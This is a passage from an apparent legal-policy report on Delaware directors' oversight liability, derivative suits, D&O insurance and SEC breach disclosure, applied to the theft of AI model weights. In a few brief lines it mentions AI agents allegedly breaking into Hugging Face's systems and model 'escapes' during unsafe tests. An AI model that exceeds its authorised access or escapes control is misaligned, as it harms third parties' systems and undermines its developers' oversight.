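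Will dismissed the suit in October 2021. The claim about poor checks before the purchase came too late. For the years after the purchase, she found no facts suggesting that the directors had completely failed to oversee security or had knowingly left legal violations in place. She agreed that cybersecurity needed boards' attention but would not lower the standard for liability just because the threat was serious. Troutman Pepper's *Delaware Court of Chancery Highlights Seriousness of Cybersecurity Concerns* (2021) quotes her view that Marriott was "the victim of an illegal act rather than the perpetrator."

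Hackers, whom the US government later linked to Russian intelligence, hid malicious code in an update to SolarWinds' network software. Thousands of customers, including federal agencies, installed the update, and the hackers used it to get into some of their systems. Shareholders alleged that directors had received repeated warnings about weak passwords and other basic failings, as CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses Delaware Decision on Caremark Liability for Cybersecurity Failure* (2022) recounts.

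According to Frantz Ward's *Boards, Executives, and the Law* (2026), two board committees were responsible for cybersecurity and discussed it, but never reported to the full board before the attack. A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Claims Alleging Breaches Of Fiduciary Duty* reports that Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock called cybersecurity "mission critical" for an online service provider and considered the oversight described in the complaint "far from ideal". He still dismissed the case in September 2022, and the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed his decision in 2023.

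Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Chancery Court Addresses Board Responsibility Under Caremark for Cybersecurity Risk* (2022) lists Glasscock's reasons. The directors had not let the company itself break the law, they had at least a minimal reporting system, and they had not ignored warnings so clear that ignoring them implied a deliberate breach of duty. The shareholders had cited guidance from regulators and the New York Stock Exchange, but he did not think it amounted to law requiring particular security measures.

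SolarWinds seems the closest precedent for a theft of model weights. The hackers were probably working for a state, the company's product made it an attractive target, and much of the harm fell on other organizations. Glasscock still treated how much to spend on stopping hackers as the board's decision.

### Breaking the law and misjudging a risk

Glasscock based his reasoning on a distinction between legal risk and business risk. Directors may not choose to break the law, however profitable it would be, so they must try to learn whether the company is breaking it and act if they find that it is. Almost everything else involves a trade-off. A board may decide that a safer network is not worth the cost, just as it may decide to enter a risky market. Hogan Lovells' *SolarWinds Caremark liability rejected in cybersecurity oversight claim* reports his observation that, historically, only violations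 of "positive law" (statutes, regulations and other binding rules) had led to viable oversight claims.

An older case shows why judges distinguish business risks from legal compliance risks. Citigroup's shareholders sued its directors for failing to foresee huge losses on subprime mortgages. Chancellor William Chandler dismissed most of the suit in 2009 because punishing directors for a business decision that lost money would mean judging it in hindsight. In the Boeing case, Zurn quoted a description of business risks as "shades of gray" and legal compliance risks as "black and white."

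The same security practice can be either a business risk or a violation of law. Letting 50 people copy a model's weights is a business risk if no rule limits the number, but it breaks the law if the developer publicly promised a limit of 40 in a safety framework that a statute requires it to follow. The weights are equally hard to steal in both cases, and the danger to the public is the same.

Glasscock could imagine an "extreme hypothetical" in which directors handled a business risk in such bad faith that they would be liable, but he knew of no Delaware case that had imposed such liability.

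### Claims that survived and claims that failed

Claims are most likely to survive when the board had no oversight system at all. Teligent, a drug company, went bankrupt after years of trouble with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The complaint alleged that for a long time its board had no committee for FDA compliance and no rule requiring managers to tell directors about violations. In September 2025 the Court of Chancery let a claim that former directors had no such system go ahead. Many boards might rely on occasional messages from managers, but Jenner & Block's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal of Caremark Oversight Claims in Teligent Case* explains that such messages did not count as a system in that case, because managers could decide whether and when to report.

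The court dismissed the ignored-warnings claim in the same case. The board had heard about some FDA warning letters and inspections but apparently did not learn how serious they were. The two claims can undermine each other, because evidence that information never reached the board makes it harder to show that directors understood the information and ignored it.

Claims against Teligent's chief executive and chief scientific officer also survived, because FDA compliance was part of their jobs and they had allegedly failed to report known problems. The court dismissed the claim against the chief financial officer, who was not responsible for FDA compliance. The judge applied an easier standard than shareholders face in a derivative suit, because the company itself was suing after its bankruptcy.

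Will dismissed a very different case in March 2026. B. Riley, a financial company, had put $216.5 million into buying Franchise Group, a business run by Brian Kahn, a friend of B. Riley's founder. Prosecutors then uncovered a fraud at another firm, Prophecy, and the press soon named Kahn as a co-conspirator. B. Riley eventually wrote off about $490 million. Its board had an audit committee that met regularly, and it hired two law firms to investigate after the fraud came out.

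According to Will, the alleged warnings, such as falling forecasts and lower credit ratings, pointed to a bad investment, not a crime. The oversight duty also covers only lawbreaking inside the directors' own company, and this fraud happened elsewhere. By the same reasoning, an AI developer's directors need not monitor whether suppliers such as Amazon or Google obey the law, but they must still monitor their own company's compliance with its legal duties when its weights are stored on a supplier's machines.

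The Boeing decision of August 2026 is even more favorable to directors, because lawbreaking was clearly at issue. In January 2024 a panel called a door plug flew off a Boeing 737 at about 15,000 feet, slightly injuring eight people. Workers had removed four bolts during a repair and had not replaced them or recorded the removal. The Federal Aviation Administration later alleged 97 breaches of its rules in an audit of Boeing and a supplier, according to the opinion on the Delaware Courts website.

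Zurn dismissed the claims because the board had been paying attention. After two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, it had created an aerospace safety committee, which met within a day of the later accident. Larkin, Bookout and Bannon note in *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* that 95 pages of the complaint covered reports the board had received. Zurn saw these reports as evidence that directors were doing their job. She also pointed out that they had slowed production to improve safety.

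The plaintiffs argued that nearly every report was a warning the board had ignored. Zurn agreed with Boeing that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is", according to *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability* by Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley, whose firm represents Boeing and its directors. A warning must also be "sufficiently similar" to the later disaster, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision* (2026). On that view, Cathedral's break-in to Anthropic's business software would be weak evidence in a suit over stolen weights, because the break-in did not reach the weights.

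Boeing's history shows why a reporting system matters. In 2021, Judge Zurn let claims over the two crashes proceed. Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety when the crashes happened. By 2024 it had one, with regular reports, and Zurn dismissed the new claims.

### The Blue Bell trial

These rulings decided only whether a case could continue, not whether directors had acted in bad faith. The case against Blue Bell's leaders was the first oversight claim to reach trial in the Court of Chancery. The trial came years after the 2019 ruling. A board committee first investigated, the company then decided to pursue the claims itself, and in 2024 it handed them back to the estate of the original plaintiff, who had died.

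Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook heard five days of evidence between February 24 and March 25, 2026. Paul Kruse, Blue Bell's former chief executive, testified that its leaders regularly reviewed inspection reports and that the board met monthly and kept detailed minutes (Kay, 2026, *Former Blue Bell CEO Defends Safety Practices*). But Andy Kollman, who had been in charge of quality control, said the company found possible listeria in products in 2011 and its chief executive stopped further testing and sold them anyway (Kay, 2026, *Blue Bell Exec Says Then-CEO Rejected Testing*).

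Cook pressed the company's leaders on what they knew about contamination, when they learned of it and what they did, according to Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Executive Grilled on US Army’s Sanitation Concerns* (2026). After the trial, the directors were still very likely to win, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026), although their testimony about how warnings reached the board had surprised the court. The court does not appear to have issued a judgment by early December 2026.

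A judgment for either side would matter to AI developers because nobody yet knows how much evidence is needed to prove bad faith at trial. If the directors won despite having almost no formal system for food safety, it would be hard to imagine any board losing a similar case. Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado, told Bloomberg Law that the court could set the standard "at such an extreme level that it has no real bite."

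### Theft by an outsider and the new security laws

If a foreign spy copied a developer's weights and the developer had broken no law, its directors would almost certainly not be liable under current case law. The company would be a victim, like Marriott, and its security budget would be a business decision, like SolarWinds'. Calling model weights mission critical would not help the plaintiff much, since Glasscock accepted that description of SolarWinds' cybersecurity and still dismissed the case.

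A plaintiff could try to use Glasscock's extreme hypothetical against directors who believed that a stolen model could help someone kill thousands of people, knew that an ordinary criminal could take it, and left it unprotected to save a small sum. That decision would be hard to call a good-faith judgment about the company's interests. But the plaintiff would need evidence of what the directors believed, and would be asking for a ruling that no Delaware judge has made.

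The new security laws give a plaintiff a better argument. Glasscock's statement that fighting outside criminals is a business matter applied only "absent statutory or regulatory obligations". Large developers now have such obligations under SB 53 and the EU AI Act, and the RAISE Act will follow in January 2027. A theft can therefore reveal that the developer also broke the law.

Deciding what to promise about security in a safety framework is still a business judgment under SB 53. But once a developer publishes its framework, the law requires the developer to follow it, so directors have a reason to monitor compliance as they would with any other regulation.

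Plaintiffs must still prove bad faith when a statute regulates the company. A regulator had accused Boeing of breaking many regulations, but its directors won because they had been trying to deal with the problems. An ignored-warnings claim also fails against a director who did not know of the breach. The new laws mainly increase the risk of liability for a board that knows its company is breaking a specific rule and lets it continue, or one that never tried to find out whether the company was complying.

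The outcome of a case could depend on how specific the rule is. On October 30, 2026, Vice Chancellor Paul Fioravanti dismissed a shareholder suit against directors of Illumina, who had completed a takeover despite a European Commission order to wait. The Commission fined the company about €432 million, and the shareholders alleged that the directors had knowingly broken the law. But the EU's highest court later found that the Commission had no jurisdiction, and the Commission withdrew the fine. Fioravanti held that nobody can break a law that does not apply to them, according to A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Dismisses Massey Claims Arising From Close Of Merger* (2026). The directors had also taken extensive legal advice and believed the takeover was lawful, and he saw their decision as a business judgment about "uncertain regulatory risk."

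Directors could use the same defense against much of European security law. Lawyers can reasonably disagree about whether NIS2 covers AI developers and about how much protection is "adequate" under the AI Act. A board that took good advice and chose a defensible reading would probably be safe even if a regulator later disagreed. The board would have much less room to argue about the meaning of a published promise that two people must approve every copy of the weights.

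Directors may have a weaker defense when a developer's own models carry out the break-in. California alleges that OpenAI acted unlawfully by letting its agents enter Hugging Face's systems. If a court agreed, OpenAI's directors could not rely on the reasoning that protected Marriott's directors. If the same thing happened again, the July intrusion would count as a very similar warning, because the directors know about it. Under the Boeing decision, though, a board committee that is overseeing repairs has a good defense even if the repairs are slow or incomplete.

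Directors may face more legal risk if a model escapes for a few days than if the company permanently loses its weights to a spy. The legal risk depends on who broke the law and has little to do with which event is more dangerous.

### Three invented boards

Three imaginary developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, are Delaware corporations that SB 53 covers. Each promised in its published framework that nobody could copy its weights without a second person's approval. At each company, 11 contractors could in fact copy them alone, and a thief used one of their accounts. The companies differ only in what their boards did:

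- Alder's directors received no reports on weights or any other part of security. Managers mentioned the subject when they felt like it.
- Birch had a security committee of two directors on a board of nine. It met every quarter and heard about the contractors in March, but never told the other seven.
- Cedar's full board heard about the contractors in March. The security chief said that closing the accounts would take two weeks and delay a product launch. The minutes state that the board "noted" the report, and nobody raised it again before the theft in October.

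| Board | Would the claim survive a motion to dismiss? | And if the company had made no promise and broken no other law? |
|---|---|---|
| Alder | Probably | Uncertain |
| Birch | Probably not | Almost certainly not |
| Cedar | Probably | Probably not |

Alder resembles Blue Bell and Teligent. Security was central to its business, the law required it to keep its promise, and its directors let managers decide what to report to them. The case against the directors would be much weaker if Alder's audit committee had discussed cybersecurity even once or twice a year. Defense lawyers would then say that a system existed and that omitting the weights was merely a flaw in it. Will accepted a similar argument about B. Riley's controls. If no law applied, Alder's case would raise a question that SolarWinds left open, because Glasscock relied partly on the existence of a minimal reporting system.

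Birch resembles SolarWinds, except that it also involves a legal violation. The violation strengthens the plaintiff's case against the two committee members, who knew of it and seem to have done nothing, but adds little to the case against the other seven directors, who had delegated oversight to a functioning committee and received no warning. A shareholder suing on the company's behalf normally has to show that at least half the board could not judge the claim fairly, so the suit would probably fail even if the two members had behaved badly.

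Cedar's directors face the greatest risk of liability. They knew about a specific breach of a legal duty, the thief exploited the weakness they had heard about, and the minutes suggest that they put the launch date ahead of compliance. The company could still argue that the directors did not realize the contractors' access broke the framework. A good security report would make that violation explicit, which is one reason to list each measure next to the promise it is supposed to meet.

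Cedar's directors could have protected themselves from liability with very little effort, though this might not have stopped the thief from taking the weights. If they had ordered a repair by June and asked about it once, a claim that they acted too slowly would probably fail, because judges do not second-guess "the timing or success" of a board's response.

Cedar's directors were right to keep minutes. Their mistake was to record the problem without deciding what to do about it. Minutes make it easier for a plaintiff to prove what the board knew, but minutes that show a real response are often the directors' best evidence. A board that avoids records and reports also starts to look like Alder's.

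### Should the standard be lower?

The best argument for the high standard is that judges see a security decision only after it has gone wrong. Every large company has weaknesses its staff know about, so after a theft a plaintiff can point to the one the thieves used and ask why nobody fixed it, even though at the time it was one item on a long list. The problem is particularly serious for AI developers because nobody yet knows how to keep out the most capable states. Under a lower standard, directors might have to pay for thefts they could not have prevented.

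A lower standard could also make boards less informed. Zurn worried that the Boeing plaintiffs were turning thorough reporting "from a best practice into evidence of disloyalty." If each report added to directors' legal risk, they would have reason to ask for fewer. They might also ask for higher pay, avoid companies that do risky but useful work, or move the company to another state. Mondaq's *Delaware Court Reaffirms Deference To Directors In Risk Management Cases* notes that other states have been telling companies that Delaware is not friendly enough to directors. Texas, for example, has written a presumption of good faith into its statutes.

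These arguments are strongest when shareholders bear the losses. Shareholders chose to invest, they profit when a risk pays off, they can spread their money across many companies, and in most companies they elect the directors, so it makes sense to let the board decide how much risk to take with their money. None of this applies to people harmed by a weapon designed with a stolen model, so the arguments are weaker when they bear the losses.

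Another weakness of the law is that a danger counts as a legal risk only once legislators have made a rule about it, and AI is changing much faster than legislation. OpenAI's and Anthropic's duties as public benefit corporations add little to their directors' liability, because Delaware's statute protects an informed and disinterested decision unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it.

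Even so, lowering the standard for oversight claims would be a clumsy way to protect the public. Only shareholders could sue, and they might prefer a fast launch to better security. Any damages would go to the developer, so the victims would gain only if fear of a lawsuit made directors more careful beforehand. Directors might instead keep better minutes of their meetings without improving security.

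A more promising approach would keep the requirement of bad faith and make the law on security more specific. Legislators could require large developers to meet a minimum standard for protecting weights, test their compliance every year and send the results to the full board. A director who knew that the company had failed the test and let it keep operating would be tolerating a clear violation of law. Delaware's existing rule covers that, even if the thief is an outsider. The standard would need regular updates and should require only defenses that exist. This approach would not compensate people harmed by a stolen model, so legislators would also have to decide whether victims could sue the developer itself.

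## How a shareholder sues directors after a breach and who pays

An oversight claim belongs to the company, so the board normally decides whether to bring it. A shareholder who wants to sue over stolen model weights must first find out what the directors knew, then convince a judge that the board cannot decide fairly. Most suits over data breaches have ended at or before that point. In the few that recovered much money, insurers paid most or all of it.

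### Inspecting the company's records

Outsiders rarely know what a board was told, and judges dismiss complaints based only on guesses, so Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law lets shareholders inspect company records before they sue. The shareholder sends a sworn demand that states a proper purpose, such as investigating possible wrongdoing, and describes the records wanted. If the company refuses or does not reply within five business days, the shareholder can ask the Court of Chancery to order the inspection.

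The shareholder needs a credible basis for suspecting wrongdoing, which means some evidence but much less than it would take to win. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands* (2025) calls the need for a proper purpose "a low bar". A news report that directors had ignored a warning would probably be enough, but a theft of weights alone probably would not, since it shows only that someone stole from the company.

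Such reports often appear months after the failure. In March 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court ruled 3-2 that judges may consider evidence that emerged after the shareholder's demand, but only in exceptional circumstances (Rosenello and Brown, 2026, *Hindsight Is 20/20*). A shareholder who sends a demand the day after a breach may therefore need to send another when more evidence emerges.

Some plaintiffs skip the inspection and take their facts from another lawsuit. In May 2026 a federal court dismissed a derivative suit against directors of Equinix, a data center operator. The suit's allegations came largely from an earlier class action, according to *We secured dismissal of a putative derivative action*, an account by the defense lawyers, Davis Polk.

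### What SB 21 changed

Before 2025, Delaware judges had increasingly let shareholders see emails as well as formal board papers, as Cooley (2025) recounts. Companies complained about the cost. Skadden's *New Day, New Rules* (2026), which welcomes the new rules, describes disputes over emails and texts that dragged on for months. In March 2025 Delaware enacted a set of amendments known as SB 21, which generally limits shareholders to a fixed list of records. The most useful ones in a security case are:

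- minutes of board and committee meetings, and records of any action taken there;
- materials that directors received in connection with those actions;
- questionnaires about the independence of directors and officers.

Goodwin (2025) describes two exceptions. If the company has no minutes, a judge can order it to produce the nearest equivalent, which might include emails. A judge can also order the company to produce other specific records if the shareholder shows a compelling need and proves, by clear and convincing evidence, that they are essential. Cooley questioned whether this second exception would leave the rule with little effect. The first decision to interpret the new rules, *Moran v. Unation* in December 2025, is somewhat reassuring for companies, since Reed Smith reads it as confirming extra hurdles for shareholders.

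SB 21 would make it harder for a shareholder to investigate a failure like the one at Hugging Face. The two OpenAI employees' emails about poor monitoring apparently reached only executives. After a similar failure, a shareholder could still get the minutes but would have to use the harder exception to get the emails. The amendments therefore do most to protect managers who kept bad news from the board, because the evidence against them is mostly in messages that directors never saw.

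The list leaves another gap because it covers materials that directors received in connection with "actions taken". If a security chief shows the board 30 slides about weak controls and the directors decide nothing, the company could argue that the slides are not on the list. The shareholder would still get the minutes, which might record only that the board discussed security.

As Frantz Ward points out, minutes are evidence, and they are now often the main evidence a shareholder can get before suing. A board gains little by keeping no minutes, because the shareholder can then seek other records. Good minutes can also end a case, because a company can insist that any complaint based on its records be treated as including those records in full. If a plaintiff quotes only an alarming sentence, the judge can still read that the directors went on to order a repair.

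### Why the board usually keeps control

A shareholder can ask the board to sue, but this is usually a mistake because, under Delaware law, asking concedes that the board can decide fairly. Judges will then respect a refusal unless the board acted in bad faith or failed to investigate reasonably. The hotel company Wyndham refused such a request after hackers stole its customers' data, and a federal judge dismissed the shareholder's suit in 2014.

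Most plaintiffs therefore try to show demand futility, meaning that the board could not fairly decide whether to sue. Under the Delaware Supreme Court's current test, from a 2021 case about Facebook, a judge considers the directors one at a time. A director cannot decide fairly if they gained personally from the wrongdoing, face a substantial likelihood of liability, or are too close to someone in either position. The suit can go ahead only if at least half the directors cannot decide fairly.

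The test generally applies to the directors in office when the suit begins, so resignations can defeat the suit. Suppose six of nine directors knew that contractors could copy the weights in breach of a legal duty and did nothing. If two of the six resign after the theft and outsiders replace them, only four compromised directors remain, and the plaintiff needs five. The suit would fail even though six people may have acted in bad faith. The new board could still sue them, but boards seldom want to sue their former colleagues.

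Exculpation makes the test even harder to meet, because directors then face no substantial likelihood of liability even for gross carelessness. The plaintiff must allege specific facts suggesting that half the board acted in bad faith or disloyally, usually before questioning any witnesses. As a result, the strict standard for oversight claims ends many suits before trial.

Since 2022 Delaware has let companies exculpate senior officers too, but not in derivative suits. A chief executive who made a grossly careless decision about security could therefore owe the company damages. But the board also controls claims against officers, so a shareholder would still have to show that half the directors could not judge the claim fairly.

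A shareholder who brings a derivative suit must also have owned shares at the time of the alleged wrong and must normally keep them throughout the case. If another company buys the developer in a merger, the developer's former shareholders usually lose the right to continue the suit.

Judges dismissed early breach suits against the boards of Wyndham, Target and Home Depot, according to The D&O Diary (2019), a blog about the liability and insurance of directors and officers (D&O). The Home Depot suit failed because the shareholders had not shown that asking the board to sue would be futile, a requirement known as demand futility. While an appeal was pending, the defendants agreed to pay $1.125 million of the plaintiffs' legal fees. A suit against the board of the restaurant chain Wendy's settled for $950,000 in legal fees and a promise of better security measures. The companies recovered no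 significant sums in any of these suits.

### Suing over a public benefit corporation's balance

Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, so a shareholder might instead argue that their directors failed to balance profit against the interests of people a stolen model could hurt. Under Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, shareholders can bring this claim only if they together own at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, either 2% or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

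Shareholders of a Delaware public benefit corporation need a minimum holding to sue over how its directors balance profit against the public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. At a private developer worth $500 billion, plaintiffs would need $10 billion of shares, which only a few of its largest backers could put together. If the same company went public, $2 million of shares would be enough. Delaware sets no minimum for an ordinary oversight suit, whereas Texas lets companies require up to 3% of shares.

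Even a plaintiff with enough shares would have trouble getting damages. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a director with no conflict of interest who fails to strike the balance is not treated as having acted in bad faith or disloyally for the purposes of exculpation, so the usual exculpation clause would protect the director from paying damages. A court order to change the company's conduct is a more realistic aim, though judges would still defer to most informed, disinterested decisions.

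### When the board tries to take the case back

Even after a suit survives a motion to dismiss, the board can regain control of it. The board can appoint a special litigation committee of directors who have no stake in the dispute and let it decide whether the suit should continue. If the committee wants to end the suit, a Delaware judge checks whether its members were independent, acted in good faith and investigated reasonably. The judge can then consider whether ending the suit is best for the company. Target, a Minnesota company, used such a committee after its 2013 breach, and the court dismissed the suits in 2016.

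These committees do not always succeed. Directors and investors in the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase sold $2.9 billion of stock when it listed, and a shareholder accused them of using inside information. After the court declined to dismiss the suit, Coinbase appointed a two-person committee. It spent 10 months reviewing roughly 60,000 documents and interviewing 21 people, then concluded in a 332-page report that the claims had no merit, according to the law firm Duane Morris.

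In January 2026 Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick refused to end the case, according to Morris James' *Grabski ex rel. Coinbase Global, Inc. v. Andreessen et al* (2026). She refused because one committee member had conflicts of interest, though she thought the report might eventually help the directors win, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Coinbase Directors Face Insider Suit for Now*. AI developers could have the same problem because their directors often come from a small circle of technology investors and founders who have put money into one another's companies.

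Cases that get past the committee stage usually settle. Meta's shareholders accused Mark Zuckerberg and other directors of repeatedly failing to stop privacy violations, including those in the Cambridge Analytica scandal, and sought at least $7 billion. The trial opened in July 2025, but the parties settled after one day of testimony. In April 2026 a Delaware court approved the $190 million settlement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Settles Cambridge Scandal for $190M* (2026). Insurers are paying the settlement, which is less than 3% of what the shareholders had sought.

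### Indemnification and insurance

Large companies nearly always promise to indemnify their directors, which means covering the costs of lawsuits over their work. If investors bring a class action for their own losses, the company can pay the directors' legal fees and any settlement, provided the directors acted in good faith. In a derivative suit, it can usually pay only the legal fees, because the settlement goes to the company, which would be paying itself. Insurers or the directors themselves then have to pay the settlement, as the insurance broker Woodruff Sawyer explains.

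The company therefore buys D&O insurance. A typical policy has three parts:

| What happens | Whom the insurer pays |
|---|---|
| The company cannot or will not indemnify a director, as with a derivative settlement | The director, or the plaintiff on the director's behalf |
| The company indemnifies a director | The company, as reimbursement |
| Investors sue the company itself for misleading them | The company, for its own costs |

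Policies usually exclude deliberate fraud, crimes and illegal profits, but often the exclusion applies only after a court has made a final finding of such conduct. A settlement contains no such finding, so the insurer still pays. Both sides therefore have a strong reason to settle before judgment. The directors avoid the risk of paying personally, and the plaintiffs don't end up with a judgment that the insurer might refuse to cover.

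Insurance thus removes much of the financial threat that directors' duties seem to carry. Allowing it makes sense because few sensible people would join a board if they could lose their house over one bad decision. But the company pays the premiums, so shareholders bear much of the cost of protecting directors from shareholders' own lawsuits. Directors who are sued mostly face lost time, publicity and embarrassment.

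Insurers have been narrowing what directors and officers (D&O) insurance covers. When cyberattacks became common, insurers discovered that older policies covered cyber losses their premiums had not accounted for, a problem the industry called "silent cyber". Many now sell separate cyber policies, which pay to investigate a breach and restore systems but often exclude shareholder suits. Some D&O policies exclude claims that arise from a breach. A board that buys both should check that at least one covers shareholder suits over a breach.

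Insurance coverage can also depend on who the attacker is. Since 2023 the Lloyd's insurance market has required its cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function or defend itself. A foreign agency's theft of model weights would probably not trigger this exclusion, though an attack on a power grid might.

AI exclusions could matter much more to developers. In 2025 the American insurer W. R. Berkley introduced an "absolute" exclusion for D&O and some other policies, which removes coverage for claims arising from the use or development of AI. A bank with such a policy would lose only part of its protection, but a frontier developer could lose nearly all of it, since almost any suit against its board would relate to AI development.

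For now, competition limits how much insurers can restrict coverage. The D&O Diary's account of a suit against Microsoft's board says buyers can easily find policies without such restrictions, but it expects insurers to become stricter when the market tightens. After a serious security failure, a developer's next policy might also cost more or cover less. That could give its board a financial reason to improve security even if no shareholder sued.

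### Yahoo

Yahoo is the clearest example of who pays. Within days of an intrusion in December 2014, its security team learned that Russian hackers had stolen data on hundreds of millions of accounts. The team told senior managers and lawyers, but the company did not tell investors for almost two years, according to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2018). By then Yahoo had agreed to sell its main business to the telephone company Verizon for $4.83 billion. It also disclosed an earlier breach from 2013, which turned out to affect all three billion of its users.

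Verizon's chief executive told a Yahoo director that a price reduction of as much as $925 million might be appropriate, but Yahoo's board refused to go that far, Fortune (2017) reported. They settled on a reduction of $350 million. Verizon announced that Yahoo would remain responsible for shareholder suits and the SEC investigation, and that the two companies would share some costs of other lawsuits and investigations.

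| Cost | Amount | Who paid | Who benefited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower sale price, 2017 | $350 million | Yahoo, and so its shareholders | Verizon |
| Class settlement, 2018 | $80 million | Yahoo, by then called Altaba | Investors who had bought its shares, and their lawyers |
| SEC penalty, 2018 | $35 million | Altaba | The US Treasury or harmed investors, since the SEC does not keep penalties |
| Derivative settlement, 2019 | $29 million | Insurers for the former directors and officers, and Verizon or its insurer | Altaba, $18.4 million; plaintiffs' lawyers, $10.6 million |

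Cleary Gottlieb's *Yahoo! Enters Proposed Settlement in Data Breach Securities Class Action* (2018) says the company agreed to pay the $80 million, though insurers may have reimbursed some of it. The *Stipulation and Agreement of Settlement* (2018) also lists the former chief executive, Marissa Mayer, and the former security chief as defendants. A payment like this moves money from all the company's shareholders to those who bought shares while it was hiding the breach, so investors in both groups partly pay themselves.

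The derivative settlement was the only one of these payments meant to make up for the directors' and officers' alleged failures. Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Yahoo Directors Settle Data-Breach Claims for $29 Million* (2018) reported that insurance would pay. The settlement did not require former directors to pay anything themselves. The plaintiffs accused Verizon of helping Yahoo's leaders, but the court's order, as quoted in The D&O Diary, leaves it unclear whether Verizon itself paid a share.

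The derivative suit returned $18.4 million to Yahoo, about 4% of the $465 million that the price cut, the class settlement and the penalty came to. Even if insurers covered the whole $80 million class settlement, the figure would be under 5%. The buyer's price cut cost Yahoo far more than any court or regulator did, and the buyer negotiated it without having to prove bad faith.

BLB&G, the law firm that brought the Yahoo derivative suit, called it the first to recover cash over a data breach. The credit bureau Equifax later settled a similar suit for $32.5 million. But Yahoo's shareholders had unusually good evidence. They alleged that executives knew about the hacks and hid them, and that some defendants sold shares before the public found out. Verizon's price cut also made the loss easy to measure. And because Verizon bought Yahoo's business rather than the company itself, the shareholders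 kept their shares and could continue the suit.

An AI developer's shareholders might find it harder to prove their losses. If a spy copied a model and the developer's revenue kept growing, shareholders would struggle to show how much the theft had cost. A failed sale or a funding round at a lower valuation would give them a firmer figure. An investor who learned of the theft before investing could demand a lower price without suing.

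### The 2026 suits against Coupang, Adobe and Microsoft

The closest recent parallel to Yahoo is Coupang, an online retailer that does most of its business in South Korea. In November 2025 it learned that a former employee had gained access to customers' accounts. The breach affected more than 33 million accounts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Coupang Executives Hit With Investor Suit Over Record Data Leak* (2026). A shareholder sued its directors and some officers in California in January 2026, alleging that they had let the company operate with inadequate security. Another shareholder sued in Washington State in March.

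Coupang (2026) listed both derivative suits as pending in its quarterly report that May. Other shareholders had asked the board to act, and one had demanded records under Section 220. The suits could take years. Earlier derivative suits over Coupang's stock market listing went on hold while a related class action proceeded, according to the docket on PacerMonitor.

Coupang's losses have since become much clearer. In October the company challenged Korean fines of 620 billion won, about $463 million, according to The News International's *Coupang files lawsuits to contest record $462 million South Korean data breach* (2026). In November a Seoul court refused an injunction against the largest part, 423 billion won, according to The Korea Times' *Court rejects injunction lawsuit by Coupang over data breach-related fine* (2026). The fines give shareholders a measurable loss and an official finding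 that the company broke the law. SolarWinds' shareholders could not point to a comparable violation. Coupang's shareholders still have to show that the directors acted in bad faith.

The suits against the boards of Adobe and Microsoft concern the data used to train the companies' AI, not a security failure. The Adobe suit, filed in April 2026, accuses 14 current and former directors and officers of knowingly letting the company train small language models on pirated books. The Microsoft suit, filed on June 30, accuses 14 people of letting the company infringe copyrights and of misleading shareholders about its AI business. The D&O Diary, a blog, covered both cases when they were new. It expected the Adobe defendants to argue that the shareholder should have asked the board to sue and that judges should respect directors' business decisions.

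Both plaintiffs built on copyright lawsuits that others had already brought against the companies. They argue that the directors approved or knowingly allowed illegal conduct, which is easier to fit into the oversight duty than a failure to prevent theft. The Microsoft complaint cites the board's regular reports on AI strategy as evidence that directors knew what was happening.

A shareholder could use the same method after a security failure. If California won its case against OpenAI and the company had to pay large penalties, a shareholder could try to recover them from directors who knew about earlier escapes and let unsafe tests continue. The state's evidence would help show that the company broke the law, but the shareholder would probably still need the board's minutes to show what the directors knew.

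## What investors must be told about a breach

Derivative suits seek money for the company. Investors can also sue for their own losses if a company misled them about its security, and these suits can cost the company far more. Alphabet paid $350 million, more than ten times what Equifax's derivative suit recovered, to settle an investor suit over a flaw that, as far as it knew, nobody had exploited.

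### The SEC's 2023 rules

Since December 2023, most companies listed in the United States have had to report a material cybersecurity incident under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the form for major events between regular reports. Information is material if a reasonable investor would weigh it in deciding whether to buy, sell or vote. The company must describe the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely effect on the business, but it can leave out technical details that would hinder its response. Foreign companies with US listings have similar duties on other forms, as SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026) notes.

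The company must file the report within four business days of deciding that the incident is material, not within four days of the intrusion or its discovery. To prevent stalling, the SEC requires companies to make that decision "without unreasonable delay" after discovering the incident. The SEC says that deliberately postponing a board committee's meeting would be unreasonable.

The rule covers computer systems that a company uses but does not own, so a theft of weights from a cloud supplier's servers would count. If a developer's own model broke into someone else's systems, that might not count, because the definition concerns danger to the reporting company's systems and information.

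The US attorney general can postpone a report that would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The delay can last up to 30 days, then up to another 30, and in extraordinary national security cases up to a further 60. F5, which makes networking products, learned in August 2025 that state-backed hackers had taken some of its source code and details of flaws it had not yet fixed. The Justice Department approved a delay in September, and F5 told investors in mid-October. Its shares fell by about 10% the next day.

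The SEC also requires each annual report to include a section on cybersecurity. The company must name any board committee that oversees cyber risk, explain how the committee learns about threats, and describe the expertise of the managers in charge. The SEC dropped a plan to make companies identify directors with cybersecurity expertise. A prospectus does not have to include this section, so Anthropic, which went public in November 2026, will probably publish its first cybersecurity section by the end of March 2027.

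compliancehub.wiki's *SEC cybersecurity rules a year of enforcement and investor scrutiny* counts 80 Form 8-Ks about cyber incidents between December 2023 and early 2025, of which only 26 used Item 1.05. Companies can use a different, voluntary item to report incidents they have not determined to be material.

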